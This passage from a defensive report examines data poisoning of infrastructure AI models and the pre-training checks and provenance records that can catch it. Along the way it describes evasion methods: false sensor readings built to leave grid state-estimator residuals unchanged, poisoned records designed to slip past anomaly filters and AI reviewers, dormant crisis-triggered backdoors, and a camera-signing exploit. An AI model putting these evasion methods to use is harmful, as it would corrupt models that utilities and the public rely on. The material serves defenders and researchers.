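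### The case that attacks are likely

Hershkovitz argues that poisoning suits an attacker because it costs little, is hard to detect and looks like ordinary decline. The memorandum advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will occur.

Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers can poison training data from the open web at low cost by buying expired domains. But an attacker who wants one city's demand forecast to fail in August needs access to that city's records, which an expired domain doesn't provide.

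Poisoning is easier to notice when a model's output is soon checked against what actually happened. A utility learns every evening whether its demand forecast was right. If the forecast is suddenly 10% too low on hot days, the engineers will see that something is wrong, although they may blame the weather or new air conditioners. A crack detector's results aren't checked daily, so if it misses a cracked joint, the mistake may stay hidden until somebody examines the joint by hand, and by FHWA's figures that person may well miss the crack too. Hershkovitz's argument about ordinary decline is therefore much stronger for inspection models than for forecasts.

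The memorandum also says that leading detection tools do little better than chance against realistic amounts of poisoned data. It says studies "repeatedly show" this, but the footnote cites only one, on models that write computer code. That study is weak support for the same claim about sensor logs or photographs of bridges.

China's Ministry of State Security published a similar warning in August 2025. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reports that the ministry cited research in which training text that was 0.01% false increased a model's harmful outputs by 11.2%. Zou does not name the research, say what counted as harmful, or give the number of false documents, which may matter more than the percentage.

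The ministry was worried about much more than attacks. It used "pollution" to cover fabricated stories, biased opinions and "recursive pollution", in which false text written by AI becomes training data for later models. Most of this can happen without an attacker. The warning is better evidence that a security ministry takes bad data seriously than that anyone is poisoning infrastructure. Zou's list of dangers from the warning covers finance, public panic and medicine. Shen Yang, a Tsinghua University professor quoted in the same article, thought malicious acts of this kind were usually isolated rather than coordinated, though their effects on public trust could add up.

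### The case that attackers have better options

An attacker who can alter a plant's data can often do more immediate damage with the same access than by poisoning training data. In the SWaT water plant, one false sensor reading could make a tank overflow. Poisoning the detector would only have stopped the alarm from sounding, and it would have taken long preparation and could still have failed. Hershkovitz's example of a state working through criminal groups is NotPetya, destructive malware that did not involve training data.

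A state that wants an outage during a future crisis might still accept a slow, unreliable method if it left nothing that looked like an attack. Hershkovitz emphasizes this possibility, describing backdoors that lie dormant until a crisis triggers them. But the attacker doesn't control the model's maintenance. In the years before the crisis, the operator may switch suppliers or retrain from a different base model, and the attacker might never find out that the backdoor was gone.

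People with smaller aims may have better reasons to try it. A contractor whose repairs keep failing would benefit if the client's model learned to grade them as sound. A customer who steals electricity would benefit if a theft detector learned to treat the stolen pattern as normal. Each already has legitimate access to some of the records and needs to cause only one kind of error in one model. The Washington inspectors and Southern Water did something similar, but they deceived a supervisor or a regulator rather than a model's developer. If infrastructure poisoning becomes common, it seems more likely to start with people like these than with a foreign intelligence service.

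Sceptics can also point out that the attackers in most of the infrastructure experiments knew or controlled a great deal. This is a good reason not to treat the success rates as probabilities, but the objection is weaker for attacks by insiders, who may have the same knowledge and access.

### Why the lack of cases settles little

The remaining sceptical argument is that confirmed cases are rare. How much this proves depends on whether anyone would have confirmed them.

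Suppose someone poisoned a model that predicts pump failures, and a pump then broke down without warning. The operator would repair the pump and might report the outage if it was large enough. To report poisoning, someone would have to suspect the model, have kept a copy of its training data, find the false records and show that they were deliberate. Few operators would do this for one pump, particularly since models often miss failures for innocent reasons. Under incident-reporting rules, operators can only report what they have recognised, so this case would probably be recorded as a mechanical failure. If the pump was still running, the poisoning would not be reported at all.

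An outsider who had to break into the historian first would be more likely to be reported under the rules. The operator might detect and report the intrusion even without knowing that the intruder had tampered with the training data. Investigators would also examine the models after a series of large blackouts caused by poisoned forecasts. The absence of publicly known cases is therefore reasonable evidence against frequent, spectacular attacks, but weak evidence against small ones by people with a login.

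Bad records can last a long time even when people are supposed to be checking them, as the falsification cases show. Southern Water manipulated its records for about seven years in a regulated industry, and the Washington records came under serious scrutiny only after a train derailed.

Nobody can calculate from this evidence how often models are poisoned, because that would require a count of poisoned models and a count of the models in use whose training data has been examined. Neither Hershkovitz nor the Chinese ministry gives either number. A utility deciding how much to spend on the problem can use measured error rates for its inspectors and a few documented frauds. For deliberate attacks, it can only judge who has access and what they would gain.

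## Which checks can find bad records before training?

A utility can check its own records before it trains a model on them, even though it may not know how likely an attack is. NSA advises operators to clean the data before every round of training or fine-tuning. Running the quickest checks first makes sense, since a computer can test millions of dates and units in minutes, while a crew might need a day to re-inspect one bridge. No check finds every bad record. NSA calls filtering the data behind large general-purpose models "a best-effort endeavor", and the same is true of filtering plant data.

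### Format, units and metadata

The first program tests whether each record is complete and readable. It rejects text in a number column, an inspection dated 31 February, or a reading with no unit, location or instrument tag.

A complete record can still be wrong, as when the replacement pressure gauge reported in the wrong unit and logged 4 bar as 58. A program can find this kind of error by looking for sudden jumps that match a conversion factor. One bar is about 14.5 pounds per square inch, so 4 bar becomes 58. If the jump falls on the day a crew replaced the gauge, the developer can be fairly sure of the cause and can convert the readings back instead of deleting them.

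Metadata can also expose some mix-ups. The two swapped bridge photographs got past the main contractor because both forms were complete. Many phones store each photograph's coordinates, and comparing those with the bridges' locations would reveal the swap, unless the bridges stand side by side. This check would do little against an attacker, who could edit the coordinates or change only the label.

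### Plausible ranges

A range check rejects values that the equipment can't produce or that lie far outside past experience. Suppose 950 genuine readings average 100, and an attacker plants 50 readings of 1,000. The mean rises to 145. If the operator rejects everything above 140, the planted readings disappear and the mean returns to 100. An attacker who knows the limit can plant 50 readings of 140 instead, but these raise the mean only to 102:

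$$\frac{950\times 100+50\times 1000}{1000}=145 \qquad\qquad \frac{950\times 100+50\times 140}{1000}=102$$

The limit also forces the attacker to plant far more records for the same effect. To raise the mean by 10, the planted records would have to make up about 1% of the data if each reading were 1,000, but 25% if each were 140.

The median resists both attacks without needing a limit. If the genuine readings are spread evenly from 80 to 120, the 50 planted readings move the median from 100 to about 101, whether their value is 1,000 or 140. But genuine extremes also have little effect on the median, so it doesn't help a model that has to predict them.

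Setting the limit is harder when the true extremes matter. The US Energy Information Administration collects hourly demand figures from the organisations that balance the country's grids. According to *Developing reliable hourly electricity demand data through screening and imputation* (Ruggles, Farnham and colleagues, 2020), the agency treats a figure as anomalous if it is missing, zero, negative, or at least 1.5 times the organisation's previous maximum. The limit is loose on purpose, because a few hours of very high demand determine how much generating capacity a region needs. A false reading of 1.4 times the old maximum would pass. Unless somebody removed it, it would also become the new maximum, and the limit would rise to 2.1 times the old maximum.

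Even a simple limit on allowed values can stop a crude attack. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) describes attacks on the inputs of a trained model that forecasts electricity prices. One attack tended to push the solar-power figures below zero, so in some cases a rule against negative values would remove much of the attack. The researchers judged that a person might not notice an attack at a tenth of full strength.

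### Physical laws

A program can also check a tank's level against its flow meters. If the tank has a floor area A, the change in its level over a time Δt should be

$$\Delta h=\frac{(q_{\text{in}}-q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t}{A}$$

where q_in and q_out are the flows in and out. A tank with a floor of 50 square metres that takes in 30 cubic metres an hour and releases 20 should rise by 0.2 metres an hour.

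Because meters aren't exact, the program has to allow some mismatch, say 0.05 metres an hour. An attacker could stay within that allowance by shifting the recorded level a further 0.04 metres every hour, or almost a metre in a day. Adding up the mismatch over the whole day would expose the steady shift, because random meter errors mostly cancel out. A real leak would also fail this check, so deleting every record that fails would remove examples that a fault detector needs.

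Control rooms run a similar check on whole power grids. Software called a state estimator finds the grid conditions that best fit all the meter readings, then flags any meter that disagrees too much with them. In a simplified version known as the DC model,

$$z=Hx+e, \qquad r=z-H\hat{x}$$

Here z is the list of readings, x is the true state of the grid, H describes the grid's layout, and e is meter error. The estimated state is x̂, and the software raises a flag if the mismatch r, called the residual, is too large. Suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any change of state the attacker likes. The estimate then moves to x̂ + c, and the residual stays the same:

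$$(z+Hc)-H(\hat{x}+c)=z-H\hat{x}=r$$

The false readings describe a grid that could exist, so the check does not flag them. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) uses such readings on a standard test grid, and notes that an attacker would have to construct them more exactly to fool the full AC model. The attacker would also need to know the grid's layout and control all the meters involved.

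An attacker can pass a simple balance check more easily. *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection* (2026) describes attacks in which the false changes in load add up to zero. If an attacker alters the records to shift 20 megawatts of load from one substation to another, total recorded demand still matches total generation. A range check at each substation might catch this change where the load is 50 megawatts, since it is 40% of the total, but would probably miss it where the load is 500 megawatts.

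Natural conditions can also produce false readings that look physically consistent. Many river gauges measure only the water level, and the agency uses a curve for that site to calculate the flow. Ice can raise the level without increasing the flow, so the calculated flow is too high. The level and flow still agree because one was calculated from the other. *HydroGEM* (Ul Haq, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists ice among the errors that fixed rules often miss, along with slow sensor drift within the historical range.

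### Neighbouring sensors

A blocked rain gauge reports no rain, which looks normal unless the reading is compared with those from nearby gauges. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) compares ways to find blocked gauges, including one that fits a single statistical distribution to the whole network's readings. Under that distribution, a zero is likely on a dry day but very unlikely when every nearby gauge records heavy rain. The researchers tested the methods on simulated blockages in networks in Oklahoma and Africa.

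Comparing a rain gauge with its neighbours works best where the neighbours are close. Poland's weather service checks its gauges every ten minutes, and *Adaptation of RainGaugeQC algorithms for quality control of rain gauge data* (Ośródka, Szturc and colleagues, 2025) extends the checks to non-professional gauges. This gives each gauge more neighbours, though some may be less reliable.

A small storm can soak one gauge and miss all the others, so a different kind of instrument is often a better check on a gauge than another gauge. China has more than 70,000 automatic weather stations, over 95% of them unstaffed. *A Machine Learning-Based Quality Control Algorithm for Heavy Rainfall Using Multi-Source Data* (2025) tested a filter on hours when a gauge reported more than 40 millimetres of rain. The filter compares the gauge's hourly total with radar, satellite measurements of cloud temperature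 and the gauge's own minute-by-minute readings. If a gauge reports 70 millimetres under a weak radar echo, the water may have come from somebody watering a garden or cleaning the gauge. Sometimes the minute-by-minute readings are enough to rule out the hourly total, because an hour whose wettest minute had less than 0.5 millimetres can't have had more than 30.

The filter found 78.9% of the bad records, and 84.4% of its flags were right. The existing threshold checks found about 63%, and about 73% of their flags were right. The researchers treated manual corrections as the truth, so these figures measure agreement with human reviewers, who could also be wrong. The filter found 93% to 95% of the bad records in winter but only 76% to 77% in summer, when most of the heavy rain fell and storms were more local.

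Neighbours are no help when they share the same fault or the same attacker.

### Duplicates and frozen readings

A program can find exact copies quickly by comparing cryptographic hashes. For near-copies, NSA suggests fuzzy matching, which scores how alike two records are, or clustering, which groups similar ones. These methods could find the pump failure that appears in both a work order and a contractor's report. They could also expose some falsified inspections. If an inspector who never visited a bridge attached last year's photograph, the two files' hashes would match. Cropping the photograph would change its hash, but a similarity search might still find the match.

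Some repeated records are useful, however. Two inspectors who independently report the same crack provide better evidence than one. The NSA advises developers who use crawled web data to consider trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. The program must therefore check who made each record before it deletes a repeat.

A frozen sensor keeps reporting the same value. Ruggles and colleagues applied eight screens to four years of US demand data, about 1.9 million hourly values. One screen flagged the third and later values in any run of identical ones. It flagged 3,861 of the roughly 9,000 values caught by all eight, more than any other screen, though a few of the values it flagged were genuine.

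How long a reading can stay the same before it is suspect depends on the equipment. A solar farm produces nothing all night, so a rule that deletes readings unchanged for three hours would delete every night's data. *R²Energy* (2026), a benchmark for wind and solar forecasting, flags output only after it has stayed identical for more than 24 hours. Either rule would catch a tank sensor stuck for a week, but neither would catch an attacker who added a tiny random change to each false reading.

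### Outliers and rare true events

An outlier test measures how unusual a value is compared with the rest of the data. *R²Energy* uses a common rule, flagging points more than three standard deviations from a station's mean. Planted values can weaken this rule because they increase the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values are spread. In the range-check example, the 50 false readings, each with a value of 1,000, raise the cut-off to about 734, and the rule still flags them. If 100 of the 1,000 readings in the data had that false value, the cut-off would rise to just over 1,000 and the rule would flag none of them.

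More extreme false readings wouldn't change that. If a share p of the readings has the same false value and the rest are close together, the distance from the mean to the false value is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations, however extreme the value is. At p = 10%, that is exactly 3. Ruggles and colleagues used the median instead of the mean, and the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) instead of the standard deviation, because extreme values have much less effect on them. They also removed the most absurd values first so that these wouldn't distort the later tests.

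Leaving such values in the data can be expensive. *Usable electricity usage data for the United States*, by a member of the same team, describes one region where four extreme hourly values would have raised the capacity to be built in a planning model's results from about 40,000 megawatts to 60,000.

Removing too much can be worse, because floods, failures and defects are also rare and extreme. Suppose a pump archive contains equal numbers of healthy readings at 2, 3 and 4 millimetres per second, and 0.2% of all readings come from failing pumps at 8, 9 and 10. A three-standard-deviation rule would delete everything above about 5.6, including every reading from a failing pump, so a model trained on the remaining data would have no examples of failure.

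Outlier tests on weather data can flag accurate records of rare events. *HadISD* (2012), a global weather dataset, does not apply its outlier test to sea-level pressure because the test frequently flagged storms. *A Regionalisation Approach for Rainfall based on Extremal Dependence* (2019) warns that rainfall values flagged as outliers may be real extremes. It is even harder to say what is normal for an infrastructure site, because the same conditions rarely recur there.

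A safer approach is to flag a suspicious value, keep the original, and look for other evidence. *HadISD* can reinstate flagged values if good data from neighbouring stations supports them. Catalyst Cooperative publishes both a cleaned version of the US demand data and the originally reported values, according to its *Timeseries Imputation*.

Replacement values should be flagged too. When the EIA adds up regional demand, it replaces an anomalous hourly value with the grid organisation's forecast if a trustworthy one exists. A forecasting model trained on those totals would learn partly from these forecasts.

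Outlier tests are also poorly suited to some of the most common errors, such as drift. Ul Haq and colleagues cite labelled US river data in which drift affected 4.26% of readings and large spikes only 0.13%. Their filter, HydroGEM, learned normal patterns of level and flow from 3,724 US stations. At 100 Canadian stations not used in its training, it detected 90.1% of the error events, which were identified from corrections made by the agency's staff. The researchers chose periods in which staff had corrected 10% to 40% of the readings, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the filter would raise in a year with few errors.

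### The cost of false alarms

Most archives contain far more good records than bad ones, so even a small false-alarm rate creates a lot of review work. If 1,000 of a million records are bad, a filter that catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones will flag 900 bad records and 9,990 good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad records | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
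| Good records | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flagged records are bad. At five minutes per flag, a reviewer would need about 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work, and 100 bad records would still get through. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a filter that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate. The Chinese rainfall filter was over 99% accurate and still missed about a fifth of the bad records.

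Deleting every flagged record without review would remove only 1% of the good data, but the good records removed would tend to be unusual ones. If the archive included 2,000 readings from floods, the filter could delete all of them without exceeding its 1% false-alarm rate.

A second filter can help if it makes different mistakes. With the same error rates, keeping only the records that both filters flag would leave 810 bad records and about 100 good ones. But two filters that look for unusual values will probably both flag the flood, so the second should use other evidence, such as radar data to check rain gauges.

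### Likely wrong labels

None of these tests can show whether a girder labelled "sound" is cracked. A common way to check labels is to train a model on nine-tenths of the archive, predict the labels of the other tenth, and repeat until every record has a prediction. A person then reviews the records where the model predicts a different label with high confidence. This works well for scattered mistakes. If clerks flip a random 5% of labels, most similar pictures still have the right label, so the flipped ones stand out.

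This check can backfire when the wrong labels agree with each other. At the relabelled joint, where the attacker made 80 of the 100 labels false, the model predicts "sound" for every crack, so the check flags the 20 correct labels. A developer who automatically "corrected" the flagged labels would make all 100 false. Inspectors who share a bias, like those who rated poor decks too highly in the US bridge study, could cause the same problem.

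False records can also sit in the middle of the data, where an outlier test is least likely to flag them. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) studied an attack that does this with wrongly labelled images. They noticed that the planted records lay unusually close together, and built four detectors based on such patterns. Two of the detectors found every planted record in two standard image sets without a false alarm. A third, which compares the labels of a record's nearest neighbours with the labels of those slightly farther away, raised false alarms.

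Those scores apply to the one attack the detectors were designed for. In a water plant, a pump running steadily produces thousands of almost identical readings, so a rule against tight clusters might flag normal operation.

### Comparison with a trusted set

A trusted set is a small collection of independently verified records, kept apart from the ordinary training data. A developer can compare the set's statistics with those of the main archive. The developer can also train a model with and without a suspect group of records, test both versions on the trusted set, and reject the group if including it makes the model less accurate.

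Deciding how much to compare is difficult. Mohus and colleagues describe three levels of checking. Counting the records reveals whether somebody added any. Comparing each feature separately reveals a change in, say, the number of corroded bridges. Their own attack passes both checks because it changes only how two features occur together, as in the example of corrosion and coastal bridges. To find it, a developer would have to compare every pair of features. A plant with 51 sensors has 1,275 pairs and 20,825 groups of three. If each comparison had a 1% false-alarm rate, about 13 of the pairs would look suspicious in clean data.

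A small trusted set may also contain too few rare, dangerous cases. If a developer verified a random 500 of the 10,000 girder images, only about five would show cracks at the relabelled joint. Even a model that missed all five would lose just one percentage point of accuracy. Removing the false labels one at a time to test their effect would reveal nothing, because the other 79 would still outnumber the true ones. The trusted set should therefore include extra examples of these rare cases.

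### Attacks designed to pass the filter

Most filters look for a difference between good and bad records, and an attacker who knows the filter can try to shrink that difference. *TraceGuard* (2026) points out that attackers in earlier experiments repeatedly shrank it without making their attacks less effective.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried the same kinds of filter on two sets of poisoned text records used to fine-tune language models, a standard set and one designed to be hard to detect.

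| Filter | Standard poisoned records found | Specially designed records found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual word frequencies | 100% | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Word frequencies, compared with a clean version of the data | – | 4.3–5.4% | – |
| AI reviewer | 100% | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
| AI reviewer with a full description of the attack | – | 1.4–5.8% | – |

The filters were almost useless against the specially designed records, which they flagged about as rarely as clean ones. But every record in these training sets was poisoned, which few attackers could arrange at a utility. The researchers also didn't test whether human reviewers would notice anything wrong.

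*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for text contributed by the public. It tested three anomaly detectors and an AI reviewer, and most configurations found no poisoned examples. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026), an Anthropic study, found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

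A high detection rate may not be enough either, because the success of some backdoors depends more on the number of bad records that remain than on the percentage removed. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) tested a filter for systems that recognise spoken commands. The filter removed over 98% of the poisoned recordings in most tests and never removed more than 8% of the good ones. But in one setting, removing 99% still left 54 poisoned recordings, and a few dozen were enough to raise the attack's success rate sharply.

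None of these filters was tested on plant sensor logs or inspection photographs. The results may be too pessimistic for sensor data, because an attacker has more freedom with text than with a tank level that must match two flow meters. The results are more worrying for inspection records, where a clean-label attack may leave both the picture and its label looking right. *TraceGuard* proposes searching for patterns that poisoned examples must share for the attack to work, since those patterns should be harder to disguise.

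### Re-inspection in the field

Going back to the site can expose a false record even if it looks perfect in the database. If a share p of the records is bad, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of records are bad, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, but if only 0.1% are bad, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. At the relabelled joint, the false labels make up 0.8% of the archive, so 100 random visits would have a 55% chance of including one.

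Sampling by group is far more efficient. Ten visits to cracked joints of that type would find about eight false labels on average. The operator doesn't know in advance which joints are cracked or which type an attacker chose, but could visit some joints of every type and make extra visits where a missed crack would be most dangerous.

The second inspection has to be better than the first. If a second inspector noticed only 3.9% of cracks, the rate for weld cracks in the US bridge study, they would have about a 73% chance of missing the cracks behind all eight false labels, in which case the operator would wrongly conclude that the records were sound. A different inspector with more time, closer access or ultrasonic equipment would give a more useful answer.

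Some records can't be verified by re-inspection. A crack may have grown since the first visit, so a different result on a second visit doesn't prove that the old label was wrong. A flow reading from last March can't be repeated, so the developer can only trace where the number came from and who has changed it since.

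## What can records of where data came from prove?

To trace an old flow reading, plant operators need to know which meter produced it and who has changed it since. This history is called the reading's provenance. If it is kept in a spreadsheet, someone who can falsify the reading can often falsify the history too. The NSA therefore recommends protecting the history with hashes, digital signatures and an append-only log.

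### Hashes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single pixel of a photograph produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Anyone who kept the original hash can therefore detect a change to the photograph. But an intruder who can replace both the photograph and the stored hash can hide the change.

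A digital signature prevents that substitution. The signer's software signs the file's hash with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate from a trusted organisation states who owns the public key. The NSA recommends signature methods that should withstand future quantum computers, which is sensible for bridge records that may stay in use for decades.

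An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit old ones unnoticed. Each entry's code depends on the code before it:

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1} \,\|\, e_k)$$

Here H is the hash function, eₖ is the new entry, and ∥ means joining the two. Changing the fifth entry changes its code and every later one. An administrator could recompute those codes, so somebody outside the organisation should keep a copy of the latest code.

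### One signed bridge photograph

Suppose an inspector photographs a cracked bridge deck and grades it "repair soon". The camera signs the photograph along with its time and location. If the camera can't do this, the upload software signs the file instead, so the file is unprotected between the bridge and the office.

The inspector then signs the grade. The signed text has to include the photograph's hash, or somebody could attach a valid grade of "sound" to a different picture.

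A week later, a senior engineer changes the grade to "repair now", leaving the old entry in place and signing a new one that refers to it. Similarly, NSA recommends recording permanently cropped or resized copies as new entries with a note of the change.

A developer later collects 10,000 such records for training. A program hashes each record to get a code, then hashes the codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one code remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last code identifies the whole dataset version. Anyone with the deck photograph's record needs only about 14 other codes to prove that it belongs to that version. The person who approves the dataset signs the final code.

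Before training, the program recomputes that code and checks the signatures. The NSA advises operators to stop the run and audit the whole database if its certificate fails the check. An attacker could block updates by corrupting a single file, but the operator would know something was wrong and could keep using the old model.

| Step | What it proves | Attack it blocks | What can still get through |
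|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or uploader signs the photograph | The file hasn't changed since someone signed it with that key | Swapping the picture later, as the buyer of an expired domain could | A staged scene, or a change before upload |
| Inspector signs the grade | Somebody with the inspector's key gave this grade to this picture | Relabelling cracks through a database login | A mistake, a lie or a stolen key |
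| Each revision becomes a log entry | Who signed each change, and in what order | Quietly rewriting an old grade | A false revision by an authorised person |
| Approver signs the dataset's hash | Exactly which records the approver accepted | Altering the training export | Records that were already bad |
| Training program checks everything | The run started from the approved version | Training on an altered copy | Tampering with the training program itself |

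### Valid signatures on false records

The NSA cautions that signed metadata alone doesn't show whether content is "true". If an authorised inspector signs "no defect" for a cracked girder, the report passes every check in the table. Signing the reports in the US bridge study would not have revealed the weld cracks that the inspectors missed. A replacement gauge that reports in psi can log 4 bar as 58 and sign that reading.

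Signatures make some false reports harder to submit. If an inspector skipped a visit and submitted last year's photograph, the signed date would show that it was old. To get a photograph with a current signed date, the inspector would have to go to the bridge, tamper with the camera, or photograph a convincing print. But an inspector who does go can still photograph the sound end of a cracked girder.

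### Content credentials in use

Camera and phone makers already sell some of the necessary equipment. Content credentials are signed metadata that describe a file's origin and edits in a common format. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), a guidance sheet issued with three partner agencies, explains that a device can attach them when it takes a picture, or software can add them on export. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* introduces a testing programme with two security levels and reports that Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher one, so an inspector may not need a special camera.

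C2PA (2026), the coalition that publishes the format, reports more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications. Because this figure counts organisations, it is a poor guide to how many photographs carry credentials, especially photographs of bridges.

The format also identifies the camera better than it identifies the inspector. Its core standard has left out personal and organisational identity since January 2024, as Quinn (2025) explains in a presentation for the media standards body IPTC, and a separate group now handles identity. A bridge authority that wants a named inspector's signature on each grade would have to add that feature.

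A camera can also sign a picture that it didn't take. In August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera issue content credentials. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the photographer Adam Horshack used a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode to make it sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane. Nikon suspended the service and invalidated every certificate it had issued, so genuine photographs lost their proof as well.

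Even then, the available checking tools accepted the pug picture because they didn't check by default whether a certificate had been revoked. They rejected it once Horshack turned that check on. An operator would need to do the same before relying on signed photographs for training.

Japan has a longer-running scheme for photographs of public works. Contractors photograph a small blackboard showing details of the job along with the work. Under rules dating from a January 2017 notice by the infrastructure ministry (MLIT), they can instead add those details electronically as they take the picture. The software must use cryptography from a government list to detect tampering. MLIT wanted to prevent fraud and also to save work for supervisors and inspectors, for whom checking photographs for unauthorised edits had been a heavy burden.

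Under the 2023 version of the rules, the contractor runs the tamper check when the job is finished and submits the result with the photographs. MLIT counts the software's cost as part of the contract's allowance for managing photographs. Sites where heat, humidity or dust make the equipment hard to use can be exempt. The weak point is that contractors check their own pictures, and a supervisor might not look at the result. A town that wanted to train a model on the photographs would do better to rerun the check itself. It would also need signed damage grades, which construction photographs don't include.

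### Tracing a bad source

Provenance records may be most useful after somebody has discovered a bad source by other means. Suppose an investigation finds that an inspector invented 240 grades one spring. The log identifies those records and shows that two of the operator's five dataset versions contain them. The operator trained three models on those two versions, and a neighbouring town fine-tuned a fourth from one of those models. The operator then knows which models to examine and whom to warn. Without the log, it would have to suspect every model trained since that spring.

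The same records could have limited the damage from the two swapped bridge photographs, because the town could have checked a log of downloads to see which companies still had the wrong copy.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes an Intel prototype that automatically records the links between models and their data. Whenever a program changes a dataset or a model, the system hashes the inputs and outputs and signs a record of the operation in a protected part of the processor. Each record includes the hashes of the records behind its inputs, so an investigator can trace a model back to its data one step at a time. To find the models affected by a bad source, the investigator has to search the log for every chain of records that includes that source.

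In preliminary tests on two text-processing models, Atlas added less than 8% to the work of training. Spoczynski and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, so the figure may not apply to training a large model from scratch. The figure also excludes the staff time needed to issue keys to hundreds of inspectors and replace lost keys. The researchers found it harder to extend protection to graphics processors, which developers use for most large-scale training.

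A trace shows which models were trained on a bad record, but not how much the record changed them, so the operator has to test each model before deciding whether to retrain it. With federated learning, the trace may also end at a participating site, which keeps its own records.

### Inventories of data and models

An operator that buys a model depends on the supplier for records of where its data came from before the purchase. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a software product, so customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw in one affects them. CISA advises operators to request an SBOM from operational technology (OT) vendors and ask about the supply chain of any AI models in their products.

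In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidelines on what these lists should include for AI. The guidelines recommend ten items for each dataset, including its hash, its origin, how it was collected and labelled, and whether it is largely derived from another dataset. They also recommend listing a model's lineage, meaning the earlier models it was built from. The item on derived datasets would help buyers trace the renamed image lists described earlier.

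A dataset's hash is useful even if the supplier keeps the data secret. The buyer can't recompute the hash, but after an accident an investigator could demand the dataset and check that the supplier hadn't handed over a cleaner version.

The guidelines are voluntary, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group acknowledges that an inventory isn't enough by itself. The inventory's author is supposed to sign it, but a signed list can still leave out a dataset. The author may also be an outside party who has never had access to the model file, in which case the guidelines call for marking the file's hash as unknown.

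Inventories for public models already have large gaps. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate inventories for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public model library. Each model had more than 100 downloads. Only 39% of the inventories named a dataset. Almost all had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions, about 0.2%, were more than placeholder text.

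Most of the models in the sample were text generators, but the results were better for image classifiers, which are more like a crack detector. The inventories listed a dataset for 84% of the 1,082 image classifiers. A dataset's name alone doesn't show which version the developers used or whether a picture in it has changed. Some of the gaps may come from the tool, which found no information about training for any model. Erfan and colleagues generated these inventories from public pages, so a vendor writing one for a paying customer could do better.

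### What a supplier's certificate is worth

NSA advises buyers to strongly consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that datasets and models are free from "known compromised data". A supplier could truthfully certify this without ever having checked for compromised data.

The value of the certificate depends on how good the supplier's checks are, which its wording may not show. Suppose 5 of 100 suppliers have poisoned datasets. If their checks detect one of the five, the other 99 suppliers sign, and 4 of those have poisoned data, so a buyer's risk falls only from 5% to about 4%. If the checks detect four of the five, 96 suppliers sign and the risk falls to about 1%.

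Checking a sample of a very large dataset won't reliably reveal poisoned data. If an attacker has planted 250 images among 400 million, a supplier would have to examine nearly 5 million at random for a 95% chance of seeing one. The reviewer would then have to recognise it, which would be hard if the image and its label both looked correct. Comparing hashes against a list of known bad files takes much less work, but an attacker can avoid a match by changing one pixel of a bad file.

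A better certificate would name the datasets, describe the checks, and state how many planted test records the checks found. The NSA similarly wants suppliers to provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work. The supplier should also promise to report problems it finds later, because a certificate signed in January can't cover a bad source discovered in June.

### Old equipment, edited data and missing originals

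Many plants use old field devices that were not designed to sign their readings. CISA notes that older equipment often lacks standard data formats and computing capacity. An operator can install a small computer beside an old sensor to sign each reading as it arrives. The signature protects the reading on its way to the historian, but it doesn't help if an attacker controls the sensor, as in the water-plant experiments.

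Ordinary data preparation also breaks the link to a signed original. A developer might average a day's 86,400 one-second readings into 1,440 one-minute values, or shrink a photograph to fit a model. The new file has a different hash, and an auditor can't tell from the hash whether the change was harmless. If the developer logs the exact program and settings, an auditor can rerun the step on the signed original and compare the results. This works only if the program gives the same output every time.

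Some editing software may remove a photograph's credentials. NSA's sheet on content credentials describes a more durable version that adds an invisible watermark and a fingerprint, a code designed to match similar images, so that people can recover lost credentials. But a fingerprint that still matches after resizing might also match after the small changes an attacker makes in clean-label poisoning. A match is therefore poor proof that the copy is faithful, even though it is a good way to find the original photograph.

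Most inspection archives are older than any signing system. An authority can hash and sign its whole archive today, but signing a 2010 inspection record in 2026 can only prove that the record hasn't changed since 2026. Somebody could have altered it in the 16 years before. Comparing the archive with old backups or paper reports before signing might expose some changes. Marking the older records as signed later would stop a developer from treating them like photographs signed on site.

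Material crawled from the web may have no trusted original to compare it with. A hash can show that a saved page hasn't changed since the crawler copied it, but the page may already have been false. The NSA advises organisations that can't properly check web-crawled datasets to avoid them until better systems for establishing trust exist. A water company can follow that advice for its own data, but not always for the pre-trained models it buys.

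## How can operators limit the harm when bad data gets through?

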